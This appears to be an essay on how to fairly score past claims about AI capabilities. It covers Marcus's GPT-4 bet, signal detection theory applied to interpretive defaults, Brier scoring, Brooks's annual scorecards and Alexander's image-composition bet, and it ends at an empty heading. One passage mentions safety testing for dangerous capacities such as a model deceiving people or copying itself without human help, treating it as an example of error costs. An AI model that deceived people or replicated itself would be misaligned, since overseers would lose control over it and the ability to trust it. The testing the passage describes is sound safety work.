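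Explaining a failure commits a critic to more than reporting it does. "GPT-2 got this sum wrong" is a claim about GPT-2 alone, but adding "because it has learned only from text" extends the claim to every later model that has learned only from text. If those models get such sums right, the explanation becomes doubtful. The critic may reply that the weakness still shows up in other tasks, but then has to name them.

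By August 2020 Marcus and Davis had made this more general kind of claim, writing that more data would make a model's language more fluent but would not produce trustworthy intelligence. In June 2022 Marcus said their conclusions about GPT-3 still held for it and for its successors so far. He blamed a lack of "cognitive models of the world", which he thought more text would not supply.

He also offered Alexander a bet, with terms still open to negotiation, about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He predicted that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data. This was an explicit forecast about a successor, and it deserves credit for naming the model and the kinds of failure.

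As worded, though, the bet would have been easy to win. If Marcus and Davis had tried 500 prompts in a day and GPT-4 had got 98% of them right, they would still have had about ten failures to publish. Marcus expected that GPT-4 might produce fewer howlers per attempt than GPT-3, and that it might take a prompt of three paragraphs rather than one to produce them. A bet on the failure rate for a fixed set of new questions, with people answering the same questions for comparison, would have been more informative.

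The condition about GPT-4's design also made the bet hard to settle, because OpenAI did not publish the details. Marcus's broader claim has a similar exception. He called large language models inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world "unless hybridized with symbolic systems", meaning programs that follow explicit rules. His example of a hybrid was a language model from the company AI21. A chatbot that uses a calculator or runs its own code is arguably a hybrid too, so only its results without such tools clearly count against him. He added, "If that ever changes, I can retire", but did not say which test would show that it had.

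The psychologist Steven Pinker sees tests like Marcus's as checks on a theory of the human mind. If GPT-2 fails at simple reasoning that most children can do, that is evidence that people don't think the way GPT-2 works. A later model's success would not undo that evidence, particularly if the later model needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

On Pinker's view, the tests are not evidence of what future AI will be able to do. But someone who takes this view needs a further argument to use the failures as advice to engineers, because a machine can be useful without working like a person. Marcus's claims about GPT-4 and the value of more data go beyond Pinker's purpose, and a scorer can treat them as forecasts.

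### Claims that were out of date when made

Some denials are already wrong when published, regardless of what later systems can do. In early 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and the answer left out several states. He found mistakes in other answers too, and concluded that the excitement about human-level AI was an example of "the madness of crowds".

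Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. OpenAI already had a newer model, o1, which could work through a problem at length before answering and was available for $20 a month. A subscriber gave o1 the same request, and it listed all 50 states and added a column for population density with no obvious trouble. Marcus had also asked for a count of the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. The subscriber asked o1 to do this for the states and found no mistakes.

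This was a quick check, with one run per question, and the subscriber assumed that o1's table still contained some errors. But it is enough to show why a claim's scope matters. Marcus's examples were good evidence about the free version of ChatGPT, but poor evidence about what the best models could do at the time and even weaker evidence about whether human-level AI was near.

A claim that "AI" can't do something now covers every system that exists when the claim is made, so one existing model that can do it refutes the claim. A scorer can count this mistake against the critic without relying on hindsight, as long as the model was public and the critic could have tried it.

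Slow publication can produce the same result even when no one is careless. Bender and Koller ran their test on GPT-2 in December 2019, before anyone outside OpenAI could know how well GPT-3 would add. When they presented the paper in July 2020, their claim about all pure language models was already out of date. Dreyfus's chess story went out of date in a similar way. According to Papert, the 1967 printing of the report still included the ten-year-old's victory, although much stronger programs had appeared since the first version.

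Favorable claims can go out of date too. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell between March and June 2023, so an article written that summer from the spring results would have overstated the model's current performance. For both favorable and unfavorable claims, a scorer needs to record when the author ran the test, which version they used, when the claim appeared, and what the best available model could do on that day.

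## How the counting rule favours one default over the other

After deciding which old claims were right, a scorer still has to add up the verdicts. The total can depend more on how many of the disputed capacities were real than on whose judgement was better.

A yes-or-no claim about a capacity has four possible results:

| | The system has the capacity | The system lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attributes it | Correct attribution | False attribution |
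| Someone denies it | Missed capacity | Correct denial |

A percentage of correct claims doesn't distinguish false attributions from missed capacities. The officials who believed that the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic made the first mistake, and the researchers who decided that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects probably made the second.

### Telling cases apart and being ready to say yes

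Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on unclear evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people tend to scowl more, but some people scowl when they are concentrating, so an observer who goes by the scowl will sometimes be wrong. How often depends partly on how well the observer can tell angry people from calm ones (sensitivity) and partly on how strong a scowl has to be before the observer says "angry" (the criterion). An observer who lowers the criterion will recognise more angry people but also misjudge more calm ones.

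Psychologists calculate both from two numbers. The hit rate, H, is how often people say yes when the signal is there, and the false-alarm rate, F, is how often they say yes when it isn't:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of its area to the left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A higher d′ means people are better at telling the cases apart. A positive c means they are reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means they say it readily. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of case.

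Reluctance is easily mistaken for inability. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) briefly showed people a cross and asked which arm was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared, and about 29% of people said they had noticed nothing unusual. Psychologists have usually concluded that such people did not see the object at all. But when the researchers told these people there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

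In another of the experiments, about 7% of the people who were shown no extra object said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who were shown one. That gives a c of 0.45, so as a group people were reluctant to say yes.

An interpretive default is mainly a criterion. It determines what a person says when the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't make the evidence clearer. Someone could switch from a deflationary default to an inflationary one without learning anything about any model. A default can still affect sensitivity indirectly, for example if sceptics run more control tests and so get better evidence.

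In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticise studies of attention that report only how many targets people catch. If the number falls, people may be seeing less, or they may have become more reluctant to respond. A list of critics' failed denials has the same fault, because it can't show how often people who readily say yes do so wrongly.

### Two readers and two base rates

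Suppose Dora has a deflationary default and Ian an inflationary one. Dora credits systems with 50% of the capacities they have and 10% of those they lack. Ian credits them with 90% of the capacities they have and 50% of those they lack. Both have a d′ of 1.28 (0 − (−1.28) for Dora and 1.28 − 0 for Ian), so they are equally good at telling real capacities from absent ones. They differ only in c, which is 0.64 for Dora and −0.64 for Ian.

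Suppose they judge 100 disputed cases and the capacity is present in 30 of them, a base rate of 30%. Dora correctly attributes 15 of the 30 real capacities and correctly denies 63 of the 70 absent ones, so she is right 78 times. Ian is right about 27 real capacities and 35 absent ones, for a total of 62. If the base rate is 70%, Dora gets 35 + 27 = 62 right and Ian gets 63 + 15 = 78.

| Who is judging | Right at a 30% base rate | At 50% | At 70% |
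|---|---|---|---|
| Dora (deflationary) | 78% | 70% | 62% |
| Ian (inflationary) | 62% | 70% | 78% |
| Someone equally discerning with c = 0 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Someone who denies everything | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Someone who attributes everything | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Someone who knows nothing about AI does better than Ian by denying everything when the base rate is 30%, and better than Dora by attributing everything when it is 70%.

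Suppose models improve so quickly that the base rate rises from 30% to 70% within a few years. Dora's score falls by 16 points and Ian's rises by 16. People would probably say that Dora had lost touch and that Ian had understood AI better all along, although neither has become better or worse at judging it. Fast progress raises the scores of people who readily attribute capacities, whether or not they are discerning. If progress were slow and most of the disputed capacities stayed absent, Dora would look wise instead.

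Progress does not always raise the base rate, however. Once a model can add reliably, few people still argue about whether it can, and the dispute moves to something harder. The base rate among current disputes could therefore stay at 30% while models improve a great deal. A scorer can also change the base rate by choosing which disputes to include.

In the same example, claims carry the most information when a sceptic grants a capacity or an enthusiast denies one. At a base rate of 30%, Dora, the sceptic, attributes 22 capacities and is right about 15 of them (68%), while Ian, the enthusiast, attributes 62 and is right about only 44%. But when Ian denies a capacity, he is right 92% of the time, compared with 81% for Dora.

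### What each mistake costs

So far, both mistakes have counted equally. Suppose instead that a missed capacity costs k times as much as a false attribution, and let b be the base rate. The average cost per case is:

Dora: 0.5kb + 0.1(1 − b)

Ian: 0.1kb + 0.5(1 − b)

The two defaults score equally when a missed capacity counts k = (1 − b)/b times as much as a false attribution, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 30%, k is about 2.33. Over 100 cases, Dora misses 15 capacities and makes 7 false attributions, while Ian misses 3 and makes 35. If every mistake counts as 1, Dora is ahead with a total of 22 to Ian's 38. If a missed capacity counts as 3, Dora's total rises to 52 and Ian's to 44, so Ian is ahead on the same verdicts.

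The tie point is this simple because Ian attributes 40 percentage points more than Dora in both kinds of case. Signal detection theory also has a general formula for the best criterion, which *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* applies to decisions made by monkeys. With the costs used here, it becomes:

best c = ln[(1 − b)/(bk)] / d′

If the base rate is 30% and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is about 0.66. Dora's is 0.64, so she is about as cautious as she should be. If k is 2.33 instead, the best c is 0, and Dora and Ian are equally far from it on opposite sides.

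The right value of k depends on what people will do with the answer. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) discusses tests for dangerous capacities, such as deceiving people or operating and copying itself without human help. If testers miss one, a company may release a dangerous model. If they see one that isn't there, they may hold back a useful product or draw attention away from real harms. Testers who think a miss is ten times as bad as a false attribution should prefer Ian's default at a base rate of 30%, since his weighted errors would total 65 and Dora's 157. A hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot advise patients has more reason to fear a false attribution than a miss.

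How bad each mistake would be is a reason for acting one way or another, but it isn't evidence about the model. A tester can take precautions against a capacity without believing the model has it. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act as if the capacity is present whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, but only about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad.

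### Does either error deserve priority?

Researchers who study animal minds have argued for decades about whether there is a scientific reason to avoid one mistake more than the other. They usually start from the null hypothesis that the animal lacks the capacity. Rejecting this hypothesis when it is true is a Type I error, which here means a false attribution. Failing to reject it when it is false is a Type II error, which means missing a capacity the animal has. Psychology students learn that Type I errors are worse.

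The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 2005 that this practice favours one bias over another. Scientists guard against anthropomorphism, here the mistake of seeing human traits where there are none, but in doing so they risk "anthropectomy", the mistake of denying human traits that animals have. Sober's alternative, quoted in Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon*, is that the only "prophylactic" researchers need against either mistake is "empiricism".

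One defence of the usual practice appeals to the base rate. Fitzpatrick discusses the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that the ability to think about one's own thoughts is probably rare in nature, because it is very demanding and requires the ability to think ordinary thoughts first. If so, researchers who presume that an animal lacks it will usually be right, just as Dora is usually right when the base rate is 30%.

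Fitzpatrick replies that nobody yet knows how common the ability to think about thoughts is. The base rate also differs between species, which a single default for all animals doesn't account for. The ability is probably beyond a fruit fly's tiny brain, but it is more likely in the primates most closely related to humans.

The estimate of the base rate may also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes the argument that researchers should prefer explanations based on associative learning, in which animals link events with one another or actions with their results, because such learning is widespread. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich replies that if researchers choose this explanation whenever it fits the data, associative learning will look widespread partly because of their rule.

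Morgan's defence of his canon also relied on what evolution makes likely. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace this argument to two assumptions: an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. They consider the argument good, though their main aim is not to defend the canon. The first assumption implies that higher faculties can't be more common than lower ones. But if all of 100 species had the lower faculty and 70 also had the higher one, presuming the higher one absent would still be wrong most of the time.

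Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, argue that the statistical rule does not justify the preference at all. They present sceptics with a dilemma about what a Type II error is:

- **Failing to reject a false null hypothesis.** Researchers who do this have made no false claim, so the mistake is less serious than a Type I error. But they have not said that the animal lacks the capacity either. And nothing in the rule makes "animals lack it" the right null hypothesis. One textbook recommends choosing the dullest outcome, but some people would be amazed if apes could read minds and others would be amazed if they lacked any of our psychological capacities.
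- **Accepting a false null hypothesis.** Researchers who do this have made a false claim, just as in a Type I error, so there is no longer any reason to think it less serious.

Andrews and Huss argue that many sceptics go beyond withholding judgement and deny that other animals have a given capacity. They quote a paper which concludes that only humans evolved a certain way of reinterpreting the world and that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it". They call such a denial, when false, a "Type-IIA" error.

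A scorecard of AI claims needs to distinguish calling a capability unproven from denying that it exists. "Nobody has shown that this model understands causes" and "this model does not understand causes" may come from people with the same default, but only the second is wrong if the model does understand causes. A scorer who treats both as denials will record an error that the first person didn't make.

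In *Experiment and Animal Minds*, Mikhalevich (2014) argues that critics have focused on which of the two errors is worse and neglected the choice of null hypothesis. Mikhalevich would keep the statistical framework but choose the null hypothesis using relevant evidence and theory rather than simplicity. Researchers might then start by presuming that an animal or a model has a capacity if all its close relatives have had it.

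Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, calls Mikhalevich's proposal a step in the right direction but would abandon defaults completely. Under the proposal, an explanation gets the same privileged position whether it is ahead "by an inch or a mile". Dacey also objects that a statistical hypothesis concerns the pattern of measurements, while a theory about an animal's mind is meant to explain that pattern. Suppose researchers find that crows drop more nuts on a road when cars are coming. They can reject the statistical hypothesis that cars make no difference, but they still won't know whether the crows understand that cars crack nuts or have just learned that dropping nuts there gets them food.

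Bausman and Halina (2018) argue in *Not Null Enough* that calling the simpler theory a "null" does not entitle it to special treatment. The design and mathematics of an experiment justify treating a statistical null hypothesis differently from its rival, but that justification doesn't apply when researchers choose between theories.

Fitzpatrick's own rule is that nobody should endorse an explanation, whether it involves higher or lower processes, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. He warns that a deflationary default can also hold back research. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, a simpler explanation was that bees followed the scent of those returning. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would never have made the discovery if he had accepted that explanation.

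Rules about evidence don't settle what to do while the evidence is balanced. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed extending precautions to a whole order of animals once at least one of its species shows one credible indicator of sentience, the ability to have feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one critic found this standard too weak and another too strong. Even people who agree that animal welfare should affect the standard of evidence can disagree about where to set it.

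Rushing sees a related rule in criticism of language models by Bender and Koller and by Marcus. Under this rule, passing a behavioural test is evidence of a general cognitive ability only if the system has a feature that gives a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as a link between its words and the world. Rushing argues that, in terms of probabilities, the rule absurdly implies that failing a test is evidence that the system has that feature. The rule sets a strict criterion, and it could also lower sensitivity, because people who follow it to the letter discard evidence that might help them tell one system from another.

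### Scoring degrees of confidence

Counting correct answers has the fault that Dacey finds in defaults. Someone who thought a capacity 51% likely gets the same credit as someone who thought it 99% likely. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, takes confidence into account. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the capacity is present, 0 if it is absent). A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

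Suppose that three people judge the same ten cases, and that the capacity is present in three of them:

| Stated probability that the capacity is present | On the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 7 of 10 | 0.294 |
| 30% every time | 7 of 10 | 0.210 |
| 40% for the three real capacities, 10% for the other seven | 7 of 10 | 0.115 |

The third person's score is (3 × 0.6² + 7 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.115. All three people get the same number of answers right, because none of them ever goes above 50%. The Brier score penalises the first person for being almost certain and wrong three times, and rewards the third for telling the cases apart.

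It also gives people a reason to say what they really think. If someone believes that the probability is p but states q, the score they should expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected score is lowest, and so best, when the announced probability q equals the believed probability p. A person who believes 55% but announces 99% should expect a score about 0.19 worse than if they had announced 55%. If a scorer only counts correct answers, the exaggeration does not affect the score.

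The Brier score still depends on the base rate. Someone who states the base rate b every time gets a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.21 when the base rate is 30% but 0.09 when it is 10%. A score of 0.12 would be good in the first case and poor in the second. The Brier score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but people who know the stated probabilities can weight the mistakes differently themselves.

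Old claims about AI are hard to score mainly because few of them include a probability. A scorer who translates "almost certainly can't" as 5% is partly grading their own translation.

### Many verdicts with one cause

Suppose 50 disputes about AI have been settled, nearly all in favour of the inflationary side. If most of the disputed capacities appeared because of scaling (making networks larger and training them on more data), the verdicts largely reflect one fact, that scaling worked.

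Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much such repetition matters. If the average correlation between n verdicts is r, they fix a success rate about as precisely as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between verdicts, r, is 0.3, 50 verdicts carry about as much information as 3.2 independent ones. Even 5,000 would be equivalent to only about 3.3, because the total can never exceed 1/r. Nobody has measured this correlation for disputes about AI, so these figures only illustrate how quickly additional verdicts can stop adding much information.

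Deflationary readers can benefit from repetition too. If 40 papers credit models with common sense because of their scores on one popular test, and somebody then finds a shortcut in the test, a scorer could record 40 false attributions that all come from one flaw.

The problem is most serious when people use the record to choose a default for the next system. Suppose the base rate is 70% while scaling keeps producing new capacities and 30% once it stops. If there is an 80% chance that scaling will produce new capacities in the next system, the expected base rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Ian should then expect to be right about 75% of the time and Dora about 65%. If the chance is 50%, they should expect to do equally well, and if it is lower, Dora should expect to do better.

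The 50 old verdicts show that scaling worked in the past, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it will keep working. To judge that, people need evidence about the trend itself, such as whether each increase in computing power still brings as much improvement as the last. They also need to know whether scaling has helped with the kind of capacity in dispute, because 50 verdicts about arithmetic and programming would be a poor guide to whether the next model can identify questions it can't answer.

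## What a fair scorecard requires

A scorer can avoid many of these errors by making the important choices before knowing which side they will help. People who grade forecasts about AI have already tried most of the precautions, though usually only a few at a time.

### Eight steps

1. Fix the body of texts before looking for verdicts. It might be every paper on language models from one conference between 2020 and 2022, plus every post from four blogs, two by writers who tend to credit models with mental capacities and two by writers who tend not to. A denial that everyone still quotes then counts no more than one that everyone has forgotten. The price is a lot of dull reading, and the list will still miss what people said in talks and interviews.

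2. Extract every claim in those texts, including the cautious and the obvious ones, so that nobody can pick out an author's best or worst lines. This takes a lot of work, and it isn't always clear where one claim ends. If a sentence makes three independent assertions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the whole sentence has only a 51% chance (0.8³). Splitting sentences up therefore makes their authors look more accurate, and the scorer needs one rule for everybody.

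3. Have at least two coders record the scope of each claim without knowing who wrote it or how things turned out. They note the system, the date, and whether the author denied a capacity or only called it unproven. This keeps hindsight and loyalty out of the reading. Where coders can't help recognising an author, they can borrow a trick from Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and imagine that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber wrote the text. If that changes their judgement, they were judging the author. The drawback of blind coding is that people who don't know the outcomes often don't know the subject either.

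4. Set aside the claims that no test could settle, and report what share of each camp's claims they make up. Otherwise an argument about definitions will look like a failed prediction whenever a better model appears. But this step can also remove people with good judgement. In the 2022 audit of futurists, Luu found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, yet thought he had probably done better on the big picture than most of the others.

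5. Write down what will count as success before testing anything, including the number of attempts, the pass mark and who decides. Graders who skip this step end up arguing about the standard afterwards. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one grader had decided that AI could translate as well as bilingual people after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, while another had marked the same milestone as not reached. The cost of a precise rule is that it may test something narrower than the author meant.

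6. Test with new questions, and on the original model where it still runs. New questions guard against leaked answers, and using the original model stops a successor's abilities from deciding a claim about its predecessor. This is probably the most expensive step, since somebody has to write the questions and check that they are as hard as the old ones.

7. Grade the reasons apart from the results, using only what the author could have known. Luu points out that someone could have the same record as Ed Zitron and perfectly reasonable arguments that just didn't work out, or be right every time for bad reasons. This step protects careful people from bad luck. It needs graders who know the field well, and they are also the people most likely to remember the outcome.

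8. Publish the totals under several counting rules, together with the individual verdicts. The scorer then can't choose the one rule that favours a preferred side. There will be no single headline figure, and readers will probably quote whichever total they like best.

The coders in the third step should also report how often they agreed, after allowing for chance. Suppose each of two coders says that 70% of the claims concern a single model and 30% a wider class. If they assigned these labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree 80% of the time, they have reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance ((0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52). Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa, and it is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance.

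### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues come closest to the seventh step. They examined five well-known texts, including the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", and Dreyfus's 1965 report. They judged the Dartmouth proposal very wrong, but thought it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time, because its authors knew more about computers than almost anyone. They thought Dreyfus was often "right for the right reasons", although people in 1965 had good grounds to doubt an outsider who contradicted the experts. A scorecard that recorded only results would have left out both judgements.

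They also ignored what authors later said they had meant. Dreyfus said afterward that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but they judged him by the 1965 text, which strongly suggested that progress had a limit. This rule sensibly guards against authors remembering their claims in their own favor. A scorer should still listen when an author points to the original wording, as Dreyfus did over his sentence about amateur chess.

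Five famous texts are a poor sample, however. Armstrong and colleagues partly made up for this by using a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, which two researchers had assembled by searching the online literature. Ninety-five of the predictions included a timeline for human-level AI. With dates after 2100 excluded, the experts' estimates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so the experts disagreed with one another about as much as the non-experts did.

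For Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, they did something close to the second step. They divided its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers marked them in random order. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

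Armstrong and colleagues add the top two rows and call Kurzweil 42% correct. Counting only "true" gives 27%, and excluding the judgements the volunteers could not classify gives 48%. All three figures are far below the 102 out of 108 from an investigation Kurzweil commissioned. The volunteers were also generous about dates, accepting anything that came true by 2011.

Kurzweil's 1999 book also made predictions for 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers graded 105 statements, presented in random order, on a five-point scale with "cannot decide" in the middle. According to Slashdot, they judged 12% true and another 12% weakly true. Counting both as correct, as in the 42% score for his 2009 predictions, gives him 24% for 2019. Both sets of predictions come from the same author and book, so the most likely explanation for the lower score is that 20 years are harder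 to predict than ten. A scorer who compares people should therefore compare predictions made equally far in advance.

Armstrong and colleagues were also willing to score claims that other people would have set aside. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a computer doing the same thing would not understand Chinese either, however well it performed. That seems to predict nothing. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extracted three predictions from the surrounding discussion:

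- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who build AI from symbols and explicit rules will not succeed with that approach.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

Armstrong and colleagues marked two of the predictions they extracted from Searle correct and thought it too early to judge the one about brain-like components. Their evidence was that the field had moved away from symbols and rules. This supports the prediction about that approach, but it hardly shows that philosophy helped anyone design a better system. Extraction is useful because it can make an otherwise unscorable claim possible to score, though Armstrong and colleagues warn against using it to strengthen or weaken an argument on purpose. Searle never wrote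 these predictions in this form, so for a fair scorecard, scorers would list extracted predictions separately and ask the original author, where possible, to accept or reject them before anyone marks them.

### People who grade themselves every year

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he has never changed their wording. He marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Few forecasters have made such a public commitment, and the dates leave a grader much less to decide.

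Most of Brooks's predictions say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction comes true even if the event never happens, so it cannot show that a forecaster expected too much. Brooks predicted that freeways would have a lane for driverless cars no earlier than 2021. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, called this "technically correct" but admitted that nobody seemed to be working on it. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts this as right too, and adds that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". A more informative scorecard would include the year in which he expected each event, which he gave only for some.

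Words have also changed meaning since 2018. In his 2021 review, Brooks refused to count Waymo's taxis in a suburb of Phoenix as driverless because people still watched over them remotely. He later created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he predicted but are not what companies had promised. Although a critic could say this category lets him avoid admitting errors, he relaxed a definition to his own disadvantage in mid-2026. He had predicted that 50 large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he now counts services with remote helpers. He still marked the prediction right, some 18 months early, and settled six others before their deadlines. He may well be correct about all seven, but waiting until the deadlines would have shown whether he was.

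Brooks predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and language models fit the description. He acknowledges that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

In the 2021 review, outside the table of dated predictions, Brooks classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities". His list omits this remark, though it is the one that would most interest a scorer of interpretive defaults. A scorer who extracted every claim would have found it, but to score it they would also have needed to know what Brooks thought GPT-3 couldn't do.

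The State of AI Report has a stricter format. Each forecast names an event, a threshold and a deadline of about a year, and each mark comes with a one-line justification, so readers who disagree can check it. The authors grade their own work, and they advise readers to treat the partial marks with suspicion. Those marks decide whether the latest forecasts look worse than the ones before:

| Forecasts made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count 0 | Partials count half | Partials count 1 |
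|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The success rate fell sharply under the strictest rule and did not change under the most lenient one. The paper reports the first two totals, so readers can at least see that the choice of rule affects the result.

They also argue that nobody should compare their record with a coin toss, because most of the events they forecast were unlikely. This is fair, but a reader can't tell how unlikely without a probability for each forecast. They judge their own timing more strictly than many forecasters do. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and never changed the mark, even though chips were central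 to US export controls by 2022.

Brooks and the State of AI Report each grade one side's forecasts, which the forecasters chose themselves. Someone could use their method to grade both camps' claims about what models can do, but the graders would have to be willing to read many texts they didn't write.

### The bet about five pictures

Betting is an alternative that takes less work, because the two opponents settle the terms themselves. Each has a reason to look for loopholes before the test as well as after it.

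Scott Alexander's June 2022 bet was about OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which often drew everything a user asked for but combined it wrongly. For example, it put lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix such problems within months. A reader called Vitor thought they reflected a fundamental limitation of these systems, and wrote that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

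*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms of his bet. Alexander and his opponent wrote five prompts, one of which asked for a factory scene, painted in oils, with a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat". On 1 June 2025, they would use the best model available to generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

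In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory, reporting that Google's Imagen had correctly drawn the cat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, although the original terms did not mention robots, and he accepted one as a farmer because it was wearing a little hat.

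One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the robots had made the cat prompt easier. A model that doesn't parse grammar will tend to put a top hat on a man, because men in top hats are common in pictures, but it wouldn't have the same tendency with a robot. Other readers pointed out that the prompt doesn't make clear who is wearing the hat.

Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, then asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama because some didn't think the object on its rear was a bell. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait.

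| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, another grader gave Imagen 3 four out of five after looking at only four images per prompt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won in June 2025.

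The written terms did not prevent the dispute in 2022, but the agreement to use a judge and wait for a fixed date limited the damage. If Alexander had been the only grader, he would have recorded a win almost three years early.

The pass mark was also quite low. Suppose a model gets every detail right in only one image out of ten. It then has a 65% chance of producing at least one good image in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 77% chance of passing three or more of five equally hard prompts. Such a model would probably have won the bet for Alexander without being good at composing pictures. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting all five right on the first attempt. A model with a one-in-ten success rate would do that once in 100,000 tries on average.

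In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. It did correctly draw another new scene, set in a nightclub, where a scientist held a blue frisbee and a red basketball rested on the frisbee. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also reported success with slightly altered versions of the pictures Marcus had complained about in 2022, including a horse riding a cowboy.

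These informal tests suggest that GPT-4o had learned something more general than five pictures, though it still failed on more complicated scenes, such as Alexander's request for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. Alexander suspects that the model runs into something like the limits of human working memory. Marcus thinks the limitations are inherent in language models, and predicted that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. To score that prediction, as with his earlier offer about GPT-4, somebody would have to specify how many failures, out of how many attempts, count as easy.

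The bet bound only the two people who made it. Marcus had stayed out because he thought it was a stupid bet, so he had nothing to retract when Alexander won. Alexander used the win to support a much broader claim, that every time people had named something AI could never do without real understanding, AI had gone on to do it. He gave examples but didn't list the cases he had checked, so we can't tell from the bet whether "every time" is true.

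### Experiments that opponents design together

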